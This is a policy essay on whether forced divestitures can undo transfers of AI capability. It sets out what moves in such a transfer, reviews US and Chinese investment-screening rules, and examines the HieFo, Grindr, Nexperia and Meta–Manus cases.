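# Can transfers of AI capability be reversed once weights, code and know-how have moved?

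## What moves in a transfer of AI capability, and what would count as reversing it?

If a government orders a foreign buyer to give up an AI company, the buyer can hand back the shares, offices and servers and still have a copy of the model file and engineers who know how the sellers built it. A buyer that hands back a factory no longer has the factory. Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* drew this contrast about Manus, the Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that Beijing ordered Meta to give up in April 2026, and argued that nothing could undo what Meta's engineers had already learned. Whether that is right depends on what moved and on what "reversed" means.

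In a hypothetical case, a large technology company buys a start-up in another country and holds it for six months. During that time, the buyer's engineers copy the start-up's model onto their own servers, merge some of its code into their products, read its training notes and share an office with the people who wrote them. The start-up's home government then orders the buyer to give the company back.

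### What an AI capability consists of

The most concrete piece is the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) put the file for a leading model at several terabytes and pointed out that a thief who gets it does not need the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it.

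A developer that runs a model on its own servers and offers it over the internet can monitor how customers use it, close an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. If the buyer had only sent queries to the start-up's servers, the start-up could end the arrangement by closing the buyer's account.

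A buyer can keep some of the capability after its account is closed, because it may have saved the model's answers and trained another model on them, a practice called *distillation*. Toner cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic that three Chinese firms ran over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. Anthropic judged that the purpose was distillation. Toner says distillation cannot reproduce a whole model, but it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own.

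*Code* covers the programs that train the model and serve it to users, and the scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan and use tools. If a start-up builds agents on other companies' models, scaffolding may be most of what it has to transfer.

A *training recipe* is the data mix, the settings, the order of steps and the lessons from failed runs that let a team produce a model of a given quality. It is harder to locate than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that one recipe can exist at once as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Anyone trying to guard or recover it has to deal with all three. Some recipes are pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even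 an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A buyer who keeps the recipe can build the next model, whereas one who keeps only the weights has a single model, ready to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who had learned it early would have gained no working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. But a recipe is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The invented buyer is close to the worst case because it is a large technology company and has all of these.

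*Training data* ranges from trillions of words scraped from the web to small sets of examples written by hand for tasks the developer cares about. It can be copied like any other file. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks developers could use much of it to train advanced models.

*Tacit expertise* is skill that people pass on by working together and that nobody has fully written down. It moves when the people who have it move. For example, an experienced engineer may look at a faltering training run and know that it will recover, without being able to give a rule for predicting this.

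Using all this also takes *computing power*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the initial training of a general-purpose model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes computing power from the other inputs because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

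| Component | Copies without loss? | Does copying leave a trace? | Fades with disuse? | Who can withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Often, since the file is huge; a copy of a copy may leave none the owner can see | No, but newer models overtake it | Whoever holds a copy |
| Code | Yes, exactly | Sometimes, in repository logs | No, but it needs upkeep | Whoever holds a copy |
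| Training recipe | The written part does | Often none; a conversation is enough | The written part does not, though it goes out of date | Everyone who knows it, separately |
| Training data | Yes, exactly | Often, for large sets | No, but parts go stale | Whoever holds a copy |
| Tacit expertise | No; people must learn it | Hardly any, beyond records of who worked with whom | Yes, if people stop practising | The people themselves and, in part, their employers |
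| Computing power | No; chips are physical objects | Yes; large clusters are hard to hide | Hardware ages whether or not anyone uses it | Chip makers, cloud providers, governments |

Computing power is the easiest of these to take back, and it is the one thing the buyer never needed from the start-up.

Logs are less useful for reversing a lawful purchase than for investigating a theft. A security team investigating a theft can look for downloads that should not have happened. But after a lawful purchase, the buyer's staff were entitled to make every download, so someone has to decide which entries matter in six months of ordinary work. The logs also don't show what the engineers learned.

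The components also overlap. Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so a buyer that returned every document but kept the weights could still learn some of those methods.

### Three senses of reversal

The weakest form of reversal is *return*, in which ownership, files and access go back to where they were. The buyer transfers the shares, hands over the code repositories and loses its log-ins, and the start-up's engineers go back to working for the start-up alone. An inspector can check most of this from share registers, contracts and account records. But all of this can happen even if the buyer has kept a copy of everything.

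*Loss of use* is more demanding, because it requires that the recipient can no longer use what it received. The buyer would have to delete the weights from its servers and backups, remove the start-up's code from its own products, and retire any model that it trained on the start-up's data or outputs. Its engineers would also have to stop applying the methods they picked up, which is hard to do once they no longer remember where a habit came from. Checking is harder too, because the inspector has to establish that something is absent from systems that the buyer controls.

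The strongest sense of reversal is a *restored position*, in which the recipient is no more capable than if the transfer had never happened. Even if the buyer deletes everything, it may still know from the start-up's failed attempts that two approaches it was planning to try do not work. It can spend the saved computing time on something else, so it keeps an advantage even though it has nothing left that an inspector could find.

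Restoring the buyer's position also requires an estimate of where it would have been without the purchase, since it would have made some progress of its own in those six months. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls by about 40 percent in six months (2^(−6/8) ≈ 0.59), so a buyer that kept pace with the field would be well ahead of where it stood on the day of the purchase. Returning it to that day's position would remove progress it would have made anyway. Leaving it where it is would probably let it keep some of the gain from the purchase, and it is hard to see who could say how much.

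For the same reason, a position is sometimes restored without anyone acting to restore it. Some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Once the buyer would have had the method anyway, keeping it makes no difference. The senses of reversal therefore don't build neatly on one another, since a buyer could still be running the start-up's model and yet be no better off than it would have been without the transfer.

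### How governments review deals and undo them

*Foreign-investment screening* is government review of foreign purchases or stakes for risks to national security. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that the Treasury chairs, conducts the US reviews. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 describes the procedure. Companies file most deals voluntarily but must file some. The committee has 45 days for a review and may add up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk, it may let the deal stand under a *mitigation agreement*, which sets binding conditions such as access limits and audits. If no conditions would be adequate and the companies will not drop the deal, the committee may refer it to the President. The President then has 15 days to decide, and may prohibit the deal or require *divestiture*, a forced sale or handing back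 of a business, stake or set of assets.

Companies have a reason to file with CFIUS even when they don't have to. Once CFIUS clears a deal, neither the committee nor the President will normally reopen it, unless the companies misled the government or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. If nobody files, CFIUS can still review the deal after it has closed.

China's rules, in force since January 2021, follow a similar pattern. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has an English text in its *Investment Laws Navigator* database. A foreign buyer who would gain control of a Chinese business in a listed field, such as key technologies or important internet services, must report the deal before carrying it out and may not proceed during the review. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's comparison with the American system, gives the timetable as 15 working days for a preliminary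 look, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special one, which the authorities may extend.

Timing matters a great deal when the target is an AI company. If a government blocks the hypothetical purchase before it closes, the buyer has seen whatever the start-up showed it during negotiations, but the weights, code and team haven't moved, and the order only has to keep them where they are. If the government orders the deal undone six months after closing, someone has to find everything that moved, and some of it no longer has a specific location. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note from the law firm O'Melveny, compares the task to unscrambling eggs.

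If the Chinese authorities prohibit an investment that has already gone ahead, Article 12 of the country's rules on security review of foreign investment requires the parties to dispose of the shares or assets and take other measures to "restore the status quo before the investment was implemented", in the text UNCTAD publishes, and to eliminate the effect on national security. The official Chinese version, *外商投资安全审查办法* from China's Ministry of Commerce (2020), is just as broad. Read literally, this requirement goes well past return and comes close to a restored position, except that the baseline is the situation before the investment, not what would have happened without it. The rules contain no method for measuring whether the parties have met the requirement. They mention supporting documents and on-site inspections only for deals that the authorities approved with conditions.

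*Export control* is a separate instrument that governs which technology may leave a country, whoever owns it. Zhou lists what Chinese regulators may examine: core AI models, algorithms, source code, training methods and related know-how, any of which might need approval before going abroad. If the invented buyer acquires every share in the start-up but the files and staff stay at home, screening applies but export control may not. If the start-up emails its training code to a foreign customer and sells no shares, export control applies but screening may not. Most real acquisitions of AI companies probably raise both issues. It is doubtful that a company can avoid these rules by moving its registration abroad. Zhang (2026), writing about Manus before Beijing's order, argued that regulators look at where people wrote the code and trained the algorithms, and give little weight to the holding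 company's address.

Export control is limited as a way to undo a deal. According to O'Melveny, China's technology-export and data-transfer rules do not let the authorities control who owns a business or unwind a transaction. Screening law gives them that power, but it acts first on the shares, and officials who recover the shares must still find a way to reach a file on the buyer's server.

### What "irreversible" refers to

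People often call transfers of AI irreversible, but the word usually covers less than it seems to. Under the heading "Sharing model weights is irreversible", the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that once the public can download the weights, nobody can roll back all the existing copies, although hosting sites can take a model down and so put it out of reach of many casual users. This claim is only about publicly released weights and whether every holder can be made to lose the use of them. It does not cover a file held by a single company with a known address, which a government can order to delete it. Nor does it cover the shares in the invented start-up, which can be returned in an afternoon, or the buyer's engineers, who will remember at least some of what they learned. Someone who calls that deal irreversible has to say which of these they mean, and whether reversing it would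 mean returning what moved or restoring the buyer's earlier position.

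## What does a forced sale take back?

A forced sale takes away the owner's business and, with it, the right to enter the buildings, direct the staff and choose the customers. But if nobody reviewed the deal when it closed, the owner may have had those rights for years before the sale.

### How a government undoes a closed deal

In the United States, the President's power to force a sale comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Before using it, the President has to find credible evidence that the foreign owner might take action that threatens national security, and conclude that other laws, apart from one on economic emergencies, don't give enough authority to address the threat. Because the first finding is about what the owner might do, the government doesn't have to show that the owner has copied or misused anything. The law also obliges CFIUS to keep companies' information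 confidential, so the public rarely learns whether the owner did.

Before the government can force a sale, somebody has to notice the deal. A Treasury team looks for *non-notified* transactions, deals that the companies never brought to CFIUS. It works from tips, press reports, commercial databases, classified reporting and referrals from other agencies. CFIUS reports that it identified thousands of possible cases in 2025, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. The drop from thousands to 90 may mean that most of the deals were plainly harmless, or that the team didn't have the people to look at more of them.

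CFIUS reviewed 207 full notices filed in 2025, and only two ended with a presidential order prohibiting the purchase and requiring divestiture. The two orders probably concerned Jupiter Systems and HieFo, since the law firm Cleary counts the HieFo order as the second divestiture order of President Trump's second term. Jupiter, a California maker of video-wall equipment, had belonged to the Chinese company Suirui for more than five years when the President ordered its sale in July 2025.

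Counting orders understates how often CFIUS stops a deal, because some buyers give up before an order is issued. In seven more cases from 2025, the companies abandoned their deal after CFIUS either told them no conditions would remove the risk or proposed conditions they would not accept. In two abandoned cases CFIUS still signed an agreement to address "residual national security concerns", so officials evidently don't assume that abandoning a deal ends the risk.

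### What HieFo bought

The HieFo order is worth studying closely because the White House published it in full and a sale followed within months. EMCORE, a New Jersey aerospace and defence company, had a business making chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor suited to the lasers in fibre-optic links. Data centres, including those that run AI, use these links to move data. EMCORE had discontinued the business, and on 30 April 2024 it sold the chip assets and the manufacturing operation in Alhambra, California, to a new company called HieFo. HieFo paid $2.92 million and took on certain liabilities.

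HieFo is a Delaware company and the plant stayed in California, but HieFo counted as a foreign buyer because, according to the President's order, a Chinese citizen controlled it. HieFo's co-founder and chief executive was Genzao Zhang, whom EMCORE's *Management Team* page had listed as vice-president of engineering. EMCORE announced the sale as a management buy-out and quoted Zhang as saying HieFo had engaged "nearly all key scientists, engineers, and operation personnel" from the old business. According to PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production*, the plant was running again by 23 August 2024, and its products included a new chip design.

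The purchase therefore moved very little knowledge, because most of the engineers who ran the plant for HieFo had run it for EMCORE, and the chief executive had known the technology for years. The purchase changed who could direct those engineers, who owned the designs and who decided where the chips went.

On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to divest the EMCORE assets it had bought, twenty months after the purchase closed. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026) calls such a requirement rare. The U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* gives two reasons for the order: potential access to EMCORE's "intellectual property, proprietary know-how, and expertise", and the risk that HieFo might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States.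 It adds that HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the non-notified team had investigated the deal. EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines*, issued when the seller was under new owners, says HieFo had been unable to resolve CFIUS's concerns about who owned and controlled it.

### What the order could reach

The White House's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, first prohibits the purchase and bars HieFo, its affiliates and its foreign shareholders from holding any interest in the assets. The American members of HieFo's board don't count as affiliates for this purpose, which presumably left room for them to keep a stake. HieFo had 180 days to divest, until 1 July 2026 according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026).

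The divestment list covers contracts, inventory, equipment, money owed by customers, permits, real estate and intellectual property. It omits staff and know-how, although Treasury had named know-how and expertise as part of the risk.

Until the divestiture was complete, HieFo could not let anyone outside the company see the assets, the non-public technical information or the computer systems without permission from CFIUS. It had seven days to put in place whatever controls CFIUS thought necessary. These restrictions guard against a last-minute handover to a third party. But HieFo's own personnel kept their access, and nothing in the published text excludes the chief executive. Running the plant without its personnel would have been difficult, but letting them keep their access left the information with people who already had it.

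Other clauses stopped HieFo from evading the order while it looked for a buyer. It could not dissolve, reorganise or move assets in ways that would obstruct the sale, and every week it had to certify that it was complying and describe its progress. An owner could otherwise sell to a friend and carry on much as before, so HieFo had to give CFIUS the buyer's name and wait 30 days for an objection. CFIUS could consider whether the buyer was American and whether it had financial, family or employment ties to HieFo or its officers.

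The clause that came closest to requiring loss of use applied at the end of the divestment, when HieFo had to certify that it and its affiliates had destroyed or transferred all the intellectual property they were required to divest, including copies. CFIUS could order an audit at no cost to itself. Files on how to process a wafer, like the AI start-up's training notes, are harder to account for than patents, whose owners are listed in a public register.

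CFIUS staff could enter HieFo's premises in the United States, copy records, audit computer systems and interview employees, and they had 90 days after the certification to finish checking. The duty to divest applied to assets "wherever located", which would have included a copy on a server abroad, but the order gave inspectors no right to enter premises abroad to look for one. To detect such a copy, CFIUS would have had to rely on access logs, interviews and HieFo's own statements.

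CFIUS could also add conditions, and the President reserved the right to issue further orders. Officials could perhaps have used these powers to limit what the chief executive did next, and they may have done so privately, but the published text contains no such limit.

Fines do not seem to be much of a threat. CFIUS has fined companies for missing divestment deadlines, but each fine was under a million dollars, and according to its annual report, many breaches of mitigation agreements bring no penalty. A large technology company might well pay that much to keep a valuable model for a few more months. In a case like HieFo's, the stronger pressure comes from the Attorney General, whom the order authorises to take any steps needed to enforce it.

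### What happened to HieFo

On 3 March 2026, four months before the July deadline, the American chip company Semtech (2026) announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash, and that CFIUS had reviewed the purchase and not objected. CFIUS still had to verify the divestiture, but the order requires it to report the result only to HieFo, and it does not appear to have published a result.

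HieFo had bought a set of assets from EMCORE, whereas Semtech bought the whole of HieFo. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) had doubted that HieFo could remain a viable business without the EMCORE assets, and selling the whole company avoided that problem. It also meant that nobody had to separate the files that came from EMCORE from those HieFo's engineers had written since, because Semtech now owned all of them, along with the plant and the company that employed the staff.

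This solution would not work when a large technology company buys an AI start-up, because nobody is going to sell the entire company to recover one subsidiary. If the buyer's engineers have merged the start-up's code into their own products, somebody has to separate the two, and the buyer's own employees know best where the code went.

Semtech's chief executive, Hong Hou, cited the "people and domestic capabilities" that the purchase brought in, and Semtech began hiring and expanding at Alhambra. Its announcement does not mention Genzao Zhang. Wherever he works now, he still knows what he knew as EMCORE's head of engineering, plus whatever he learned from restarting the plant and running it for nearly two years. Restoring his position to what it was before the 2024 purchase would mean removing only what he learned in those two years, and the order has no clause for doing that.

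The price also weakens the case that forced sales deter buyers from skipping review. HieFo had paid $2.92 million in cash and taken on some liabilities, and less than two years later it sold for nearly twelve times that cash price. Some of the increase must reflect the work and money that went into restarting production, and some the demand for data-centre parts. Even so, the owners failed to file until CFIUS investigated and then lost the company, yet they seem to have made a good profit.

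The result looks better for the government on chip supply. Hou told investors on a call on 26 May 2026 that demand for one of the HieFo business's main products exceeded supply and that Semtech was expanding capacity (Insider Monkey, *Semtech Corporation (NASDAQ:SMTC) Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). During a shortage, the owner decides which customers have to wait. The owner is now an American company, and CFIUS had the chance to object to that company before the sale.

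The change of owner doesn't ensure that the chips will stay in the United States. On the same call, Hou said that large cloud companies in both the United States and China use some of Semtech's other data-centre parts. The published order doesn't restrict where the new owner may sell, though export controls might.

### Access before the sale, and a state that acted earlier

HieFo's case is fairly mild because there is no public evidence that its technology moved elsewhere. By contrast, before Grindr, a dating app for gay men and others, was sold, its foreign owner's staff had already accessed its systems. China's Beijing Kunlun Tech bought a majority of Grindr in 2016 and the rest by 2018, without asking CFIUS first. CFIUS later pressed Kunlun to sell, and it did so in 2020 for about $600 million.

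In 2019 Reuters reported that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to Grindr's database, which held private messages and the HIV status of some users. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. The sale ended Kunlun's right to look at new records, but it would not have recovered any that an engineer had already copied. Grindr's users and its new American owners might not have known about such copies. A person's HIV status also does not go out of date as an AI training method does.

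The Dutch government tried to act before the know-how had gone. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. The government said it feared that technological knowledge and production capacity were leaving Europe. In October a court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and removed almost all the shares from Wingtech's control, though Wingtech remained the owner.

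The Dutch minister could hope to keep machines and files where they were by acting early. But Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China. The Chinese government stopped exports of these chips, and carmakers in several countries began to worry about running out. On 19 November 2025, after talks with Chinese officials, the minister suspended the order. The court's measures were still in force, so the suspension did not return the chief executive to his post.

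American officials did not have this problem with HieFo, because the plant, the staff and the company were all in California. The Dutch government could control the head office, but it needed Chinese cooperation to keep chip deliveries going. Its concern about know-how may have been well founded, but it still had to make concessions because it could not control another part of the business.

### The case for forced sales

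Genzao Zhang had EMCORE's expertise before he had its plant, so undoing the purchase could never have taken that expertise from him. The missing know-how clause therefore doesn't seem to mean that the HieFo order failed at one of its main purposes. The government could still stop him from directing a team of specialists, with a working factory and a set of designs, for years to come.

Most of the risk may lie in those later years. An owner can send each new design abroad as the engineers finish it, move the best staff to another site, train their replacements, put its own people in charge and favour certain customers in a shortage. A sale ends all of this at once, and officials can check that it has ended without knowing what anyone has learned. The same applies to AI companies. A former owner may keep a copy of the current model, but if it loses the team, it doesn't receive later models.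 Because models age quickly, cutting off that supply could be worth more than recovering the old file.

This defence gets weaker the longer the buyer has owned the company. If a government orders a sale a month after closing, nearly all the harm it fears is still to come. Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years, which gave it ample time to learn whatever it wanted about Jupiter's products. Stopping it from influencing future products may still have been worthwhile, but an earlier order would have prevented more harm.

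How much a forced sale takes back also depends on what the original buyer can do on its own. HieFo was a small company whose business rested on the assets it had to give up, but a large AI developer that loses a start-up can go on improving what it kept. For some dangers, one copy is enough. If a particular model could help someone attack a power grid, a copy kept by the former owner would still pose that danger, even if the owner never saw the next version.

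HieFo was in many ways the easiest kind of buyer for a government to deal with, because its plant was in the country that gave the order and Semtech could buy the whole company. Beijing had neither advantage when it ordered Meta to give up Manus, because Meta was one of the world's largest technology companies and most of its servers and engineers were across the Pacific.

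## What did separating Manus from Meta restore?

Beijing did have two of the founders within its jurisdiction. Their company had spent much of the previous year moving out of China when they came to the capital for a meeting in March 2026, and officials then refused to let them leave the country.

### From Wuhan and Beijing to Singapore

Butterfly Effect, the start-up that makes Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an agent that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. That summer it recast itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A former employee confirmed in City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* that a planned partnership involving Alibaba's Qwen models also fell through.

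Manus's engineers had built an agent framework that works with Western companies' models, as China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) explains, and the company did not rely on a language model of its own. Most of what it had to sell was therefore the framework, the know-how behind it, a team and a fast-growing group of paying customers. Meta probably had no large file of Manus weights to return.

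Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. It promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop offering its services in China (Associated Press, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025). Xiao Hong, Manus's chief executive, said that joining Meta would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made".

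### Two reviews and a one-line order

China's commerce ministry began assessing the deal in January 2026. Chinese officials pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026), so its move to Singapore evidently hadn't resolved their concerns.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore. Officials asked them about possible breaches of the foreign-investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times first reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, and Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relayed it. Fortune notes that such bans are routine in China for people who may face an investigation.

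On 27 April the NDRC published a one-line decision from the office that runs China's security review of foreign investment. It prohibited a foreign acquisition of Manus and required all the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) pointed out. The decision came less than a month before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, which makes it harder to tell how much it had to do with Manus's technology.

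The White House's order to HieFo listed assets, set a deadline, required weekly reports and included a right to audit. The NDRC's published line has none of these terms. Press reports described wider demands that the parties restore Manus's assets in China and remove data and technology that had already passed to Meta. Those demands would fit Article 12 of the review rules, which requires restoring the earlier situation. But they aren't in the published line, and outsiders can't tell whether officials insisted on them, softened them or dropped them.

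The NDRC and other regulators had to give final approval to the plan for undoing the sale, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese summary of the Financial Times's reporting. There must therefore have been more detailed terms, but the regulators do not seem to have published what they checked before approving the plan.

### Undoing the deal

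No buyer was ready, and in May Manus considered raising up to $1 billion to buy itself back, according to The Next Web's *Manus eyes $1bn raise to buy itself out of Meta acquisition*. By mid-June its early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned instead to buy the company for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) also reported that Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China.

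Meanwhile the two companies had begun to separate their systems. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus tools on internal projects. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, summarised an internal memo, seen by Bloomberg, in which Meta told its staff to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems and start no new ones on the Manus platform.

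By then the companies had worked together for about five months. The last five weeks, more than a fifth of that time, came after the order, when everyone involved knew the deal had to be undone. HieFo, by contrast, had seven days to put controls in place. Officials may have privately imposed interim limits on Meta, but the reported cut-off began only in June.

On 11 August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again. The next day, Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that former investors had bought the company back for $2 billion. Manus deleted some users' data on 23 and 24 August and announced on 1 September that it had "formally resumed independent operations" under its founding team.

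The buyback very probably closed. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, reports that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part as existing investors in the funding round of more than $500 million that Butterfly Effect announced in October. They could hardly have been existing investors if Meta still owned the company. The $2 billion price is less certain, because Caixin's details came from one person close to Manus and Manus gave no figure in its own announcements, but it matches what other reports said the investors planned to pay.

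It is also unclear whether the founders are free to travel. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the bans, and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore. The September announcement does not give his location, and he could run the company from either Beijing or Singapore. Even if officials lifted the bans that same week, the two founders had been unable to leave China for about five months, roughly as long as their company had worked inside Meta.

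### What came back

The table uses the three senses of reversal set out at the start: return, loss of use and a restored position.

| Component | Return to Manus | Loss of use for Meta | Restored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and money | Yes, by press reports, though to a different mix of owners | Yes, Meta no longer owns the company | Roughly for Meta's cash, but it lost the growth |
| Staff | Founders lead Manus; not documented for others | Documented only for the founders | Not documented |
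| Code | Manus has its code | Not documented | Not documented |
| User data | Affected users could restore their own | Manus deleted some; not documented for any copies at Meta | Not documented |
| Agent technology in Meta's products | Does not apply | Staff had to stop using Manus tools; not documented for products | Not documented |
| What Meta's engineers learned | Does not apply | Not documented | Not documented, and hard to measure |

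The evidence is best for ownership, which did not return exactly to its earlier state. Before Meta's purchase, the largest shareholder was Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. Benchmark stayed out of the buyback, and Tencent took over its former stake and became the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's source. 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reported from Hong Kong that Tencent was not expected to hold a controlling stake. Still, Meta had promised that Manus would have no Chinese owners, and eight months later its largest shareholder was a Chinese company. This goes beyond what Article 12's wording calls for, though the Chinese government may well prefer it to the earlier arrangement.

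Meta seems to have got most of its money back but missed the gain from Manus's growth. Manus's annualised revenue rose from about $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million by June, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne, yet Meta sold it for about what it had paid. In October Manus was valued at $4 billion, twice the buyback price, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). If that figure includes the new money, the investors who bought in August had made a paper gain of nearly 75 percent in two months. HieFo's owners were also forced to sell, but they received almost twelve times the cash price they had paid, so a buyer comparing the two cases would find Beijing's version of a forced sale much less attractive.

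The order did not move Manus back to China. In August Xiao was planning to return to Singapore, and Manus told users that it stores its data there and in the United States. It is hiring again in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026), and a Chinese joint venture could prepare the way for a Hong Kong stock-market listing, though not before 2027. But if the loss that worried officials happened in the summer of 2025, when the team and its work left China, undoing the sale made in December of that year does not reverse it. Article 12 sets the baseline at the moment before the investment, when Manus was already a Singapore company.

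The founders went with Manus, and for a company of this kind, having them may matter more than having any file. Some of Manus's other engineers might have preferred to stay at Meta, and Meta might have wanted to keep them. Neither company appears to have announced how many people moved in either direction, though both must have records of it.

Manus released version 2.0 of its product on 28 September, four weeks after becoming independent, so it plainly had the code it needed. It would have had that code whether or not Meta kept a copy. There seems to be no public account of Meta deleting its copies or removing Manus's code from its own programs, or of anyone checking whether it did.

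Meta's memo about moving projects doesn't establish whether Manus's technology moved with them. "Projects" may just mean the reports, spreadsheets and automated routines that Meta's employees had made with Manus, and moving those would carry over little of its technology. The word could also mean engineering efforts that used Manus's framework, and moving those onto Meta's systems might involve rebuilding the same functions there. The instruction not to start new work on the platform fits either meaning. The memo is good evidence only that Meta stopped using Manus as a service.

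The access cut-off also seems to have protected Meta at least as much as Manus. The best-documented part of it kept Manus's staff out of Meta's data systems, a precaution any company would want before a team leaves for new owners that include Tencent. Beijing, however, was concerned about what Meta could get from Manus. China Money Network also reports that Meta stopped sharing data with Manus, but neither report establishes when Meta's engineers lost access to Manus's code. Manus's engineers also had five months to learn from Meta, and nothing suggests that either government tried to reverse that transfer of knowledge.

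### The data that users could put back

The only deletion that either company has described in any detail concerns customers' data. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told "certain users" that it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December 2025, the date of Meta's purchase. They could back up this data first and restore it to Manus from 25 August, two days after the deletion, with no deadline.

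The deletion makes more sense as a legal step, because it would be pointless as a way of removing a capability. Manus had collected the data while Meta owned the company, and some law may have prevented the data from passing directly to the new owners, whereas users were free to bring their own files. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and did not name them. They could be China's, but an American or European rule about handing personal data to a company with a large Chinese shareholder would explain the procedure at least as well, and the notice lists its deadlines in American, European and Singapore time. The deletion is therefore not proof that Beijing got transferred data removed.

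The notice also leaves open whether Meta held its own copies. This matters because step-by-step records of what an agent did on millions of real tasks could be useful for training other agents. Either way, some customers lost access for two days, and Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* describes cancelled subscriptions and partial refunds.

### How much could Meta have learned?

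Tom's Hardware was surely right that Meta's engineers will keep what they learned, but it is unclear how much they learned. If Xiao was correct that Manus would go on working as before and make its own decisions, the two groups of engineers may have had fairly little contact. But if Manus's people worked on Meta's agents from the first week, five months was enough to pass on most of the useful lessons, including which designs had failed. The reports give some support to both possibilities. Manus kept its own product and brand throughout, but its staff had access to Meta's data systems and Meta's employees were using Manus's tools.

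It is also unclear what Meta would have known without the purchase. Agent software developed quickly in those months. After Meta announced the deal, attention shifted to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and OpenAI hired its creator. Meta's engineers could have studied OpenClaw's code without buying a company, so they would have learned some of what they got from Manus within months anyway. The rest might include practical knowledge of running an agent for a very large number of paying customers, which doesn't appear in a public code repository. Nobody can tell how much that is, because nobody can observe the agents Meta would have built alone.

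### Did the order fail?

On one reading, the order failed. Chinese officials were worried about technology leaving for an American rival, but they let five months pass before access ended, and there is no public evidence that Meta lost the use of any code or method. If the aim was to make Meta no better at building agents than it would have been without Manus, the order came far too late, and we should assume it failed at least in part. There is also no public evidence that Meta gained much, such as a Meta product that visibly depends on Manus's work.

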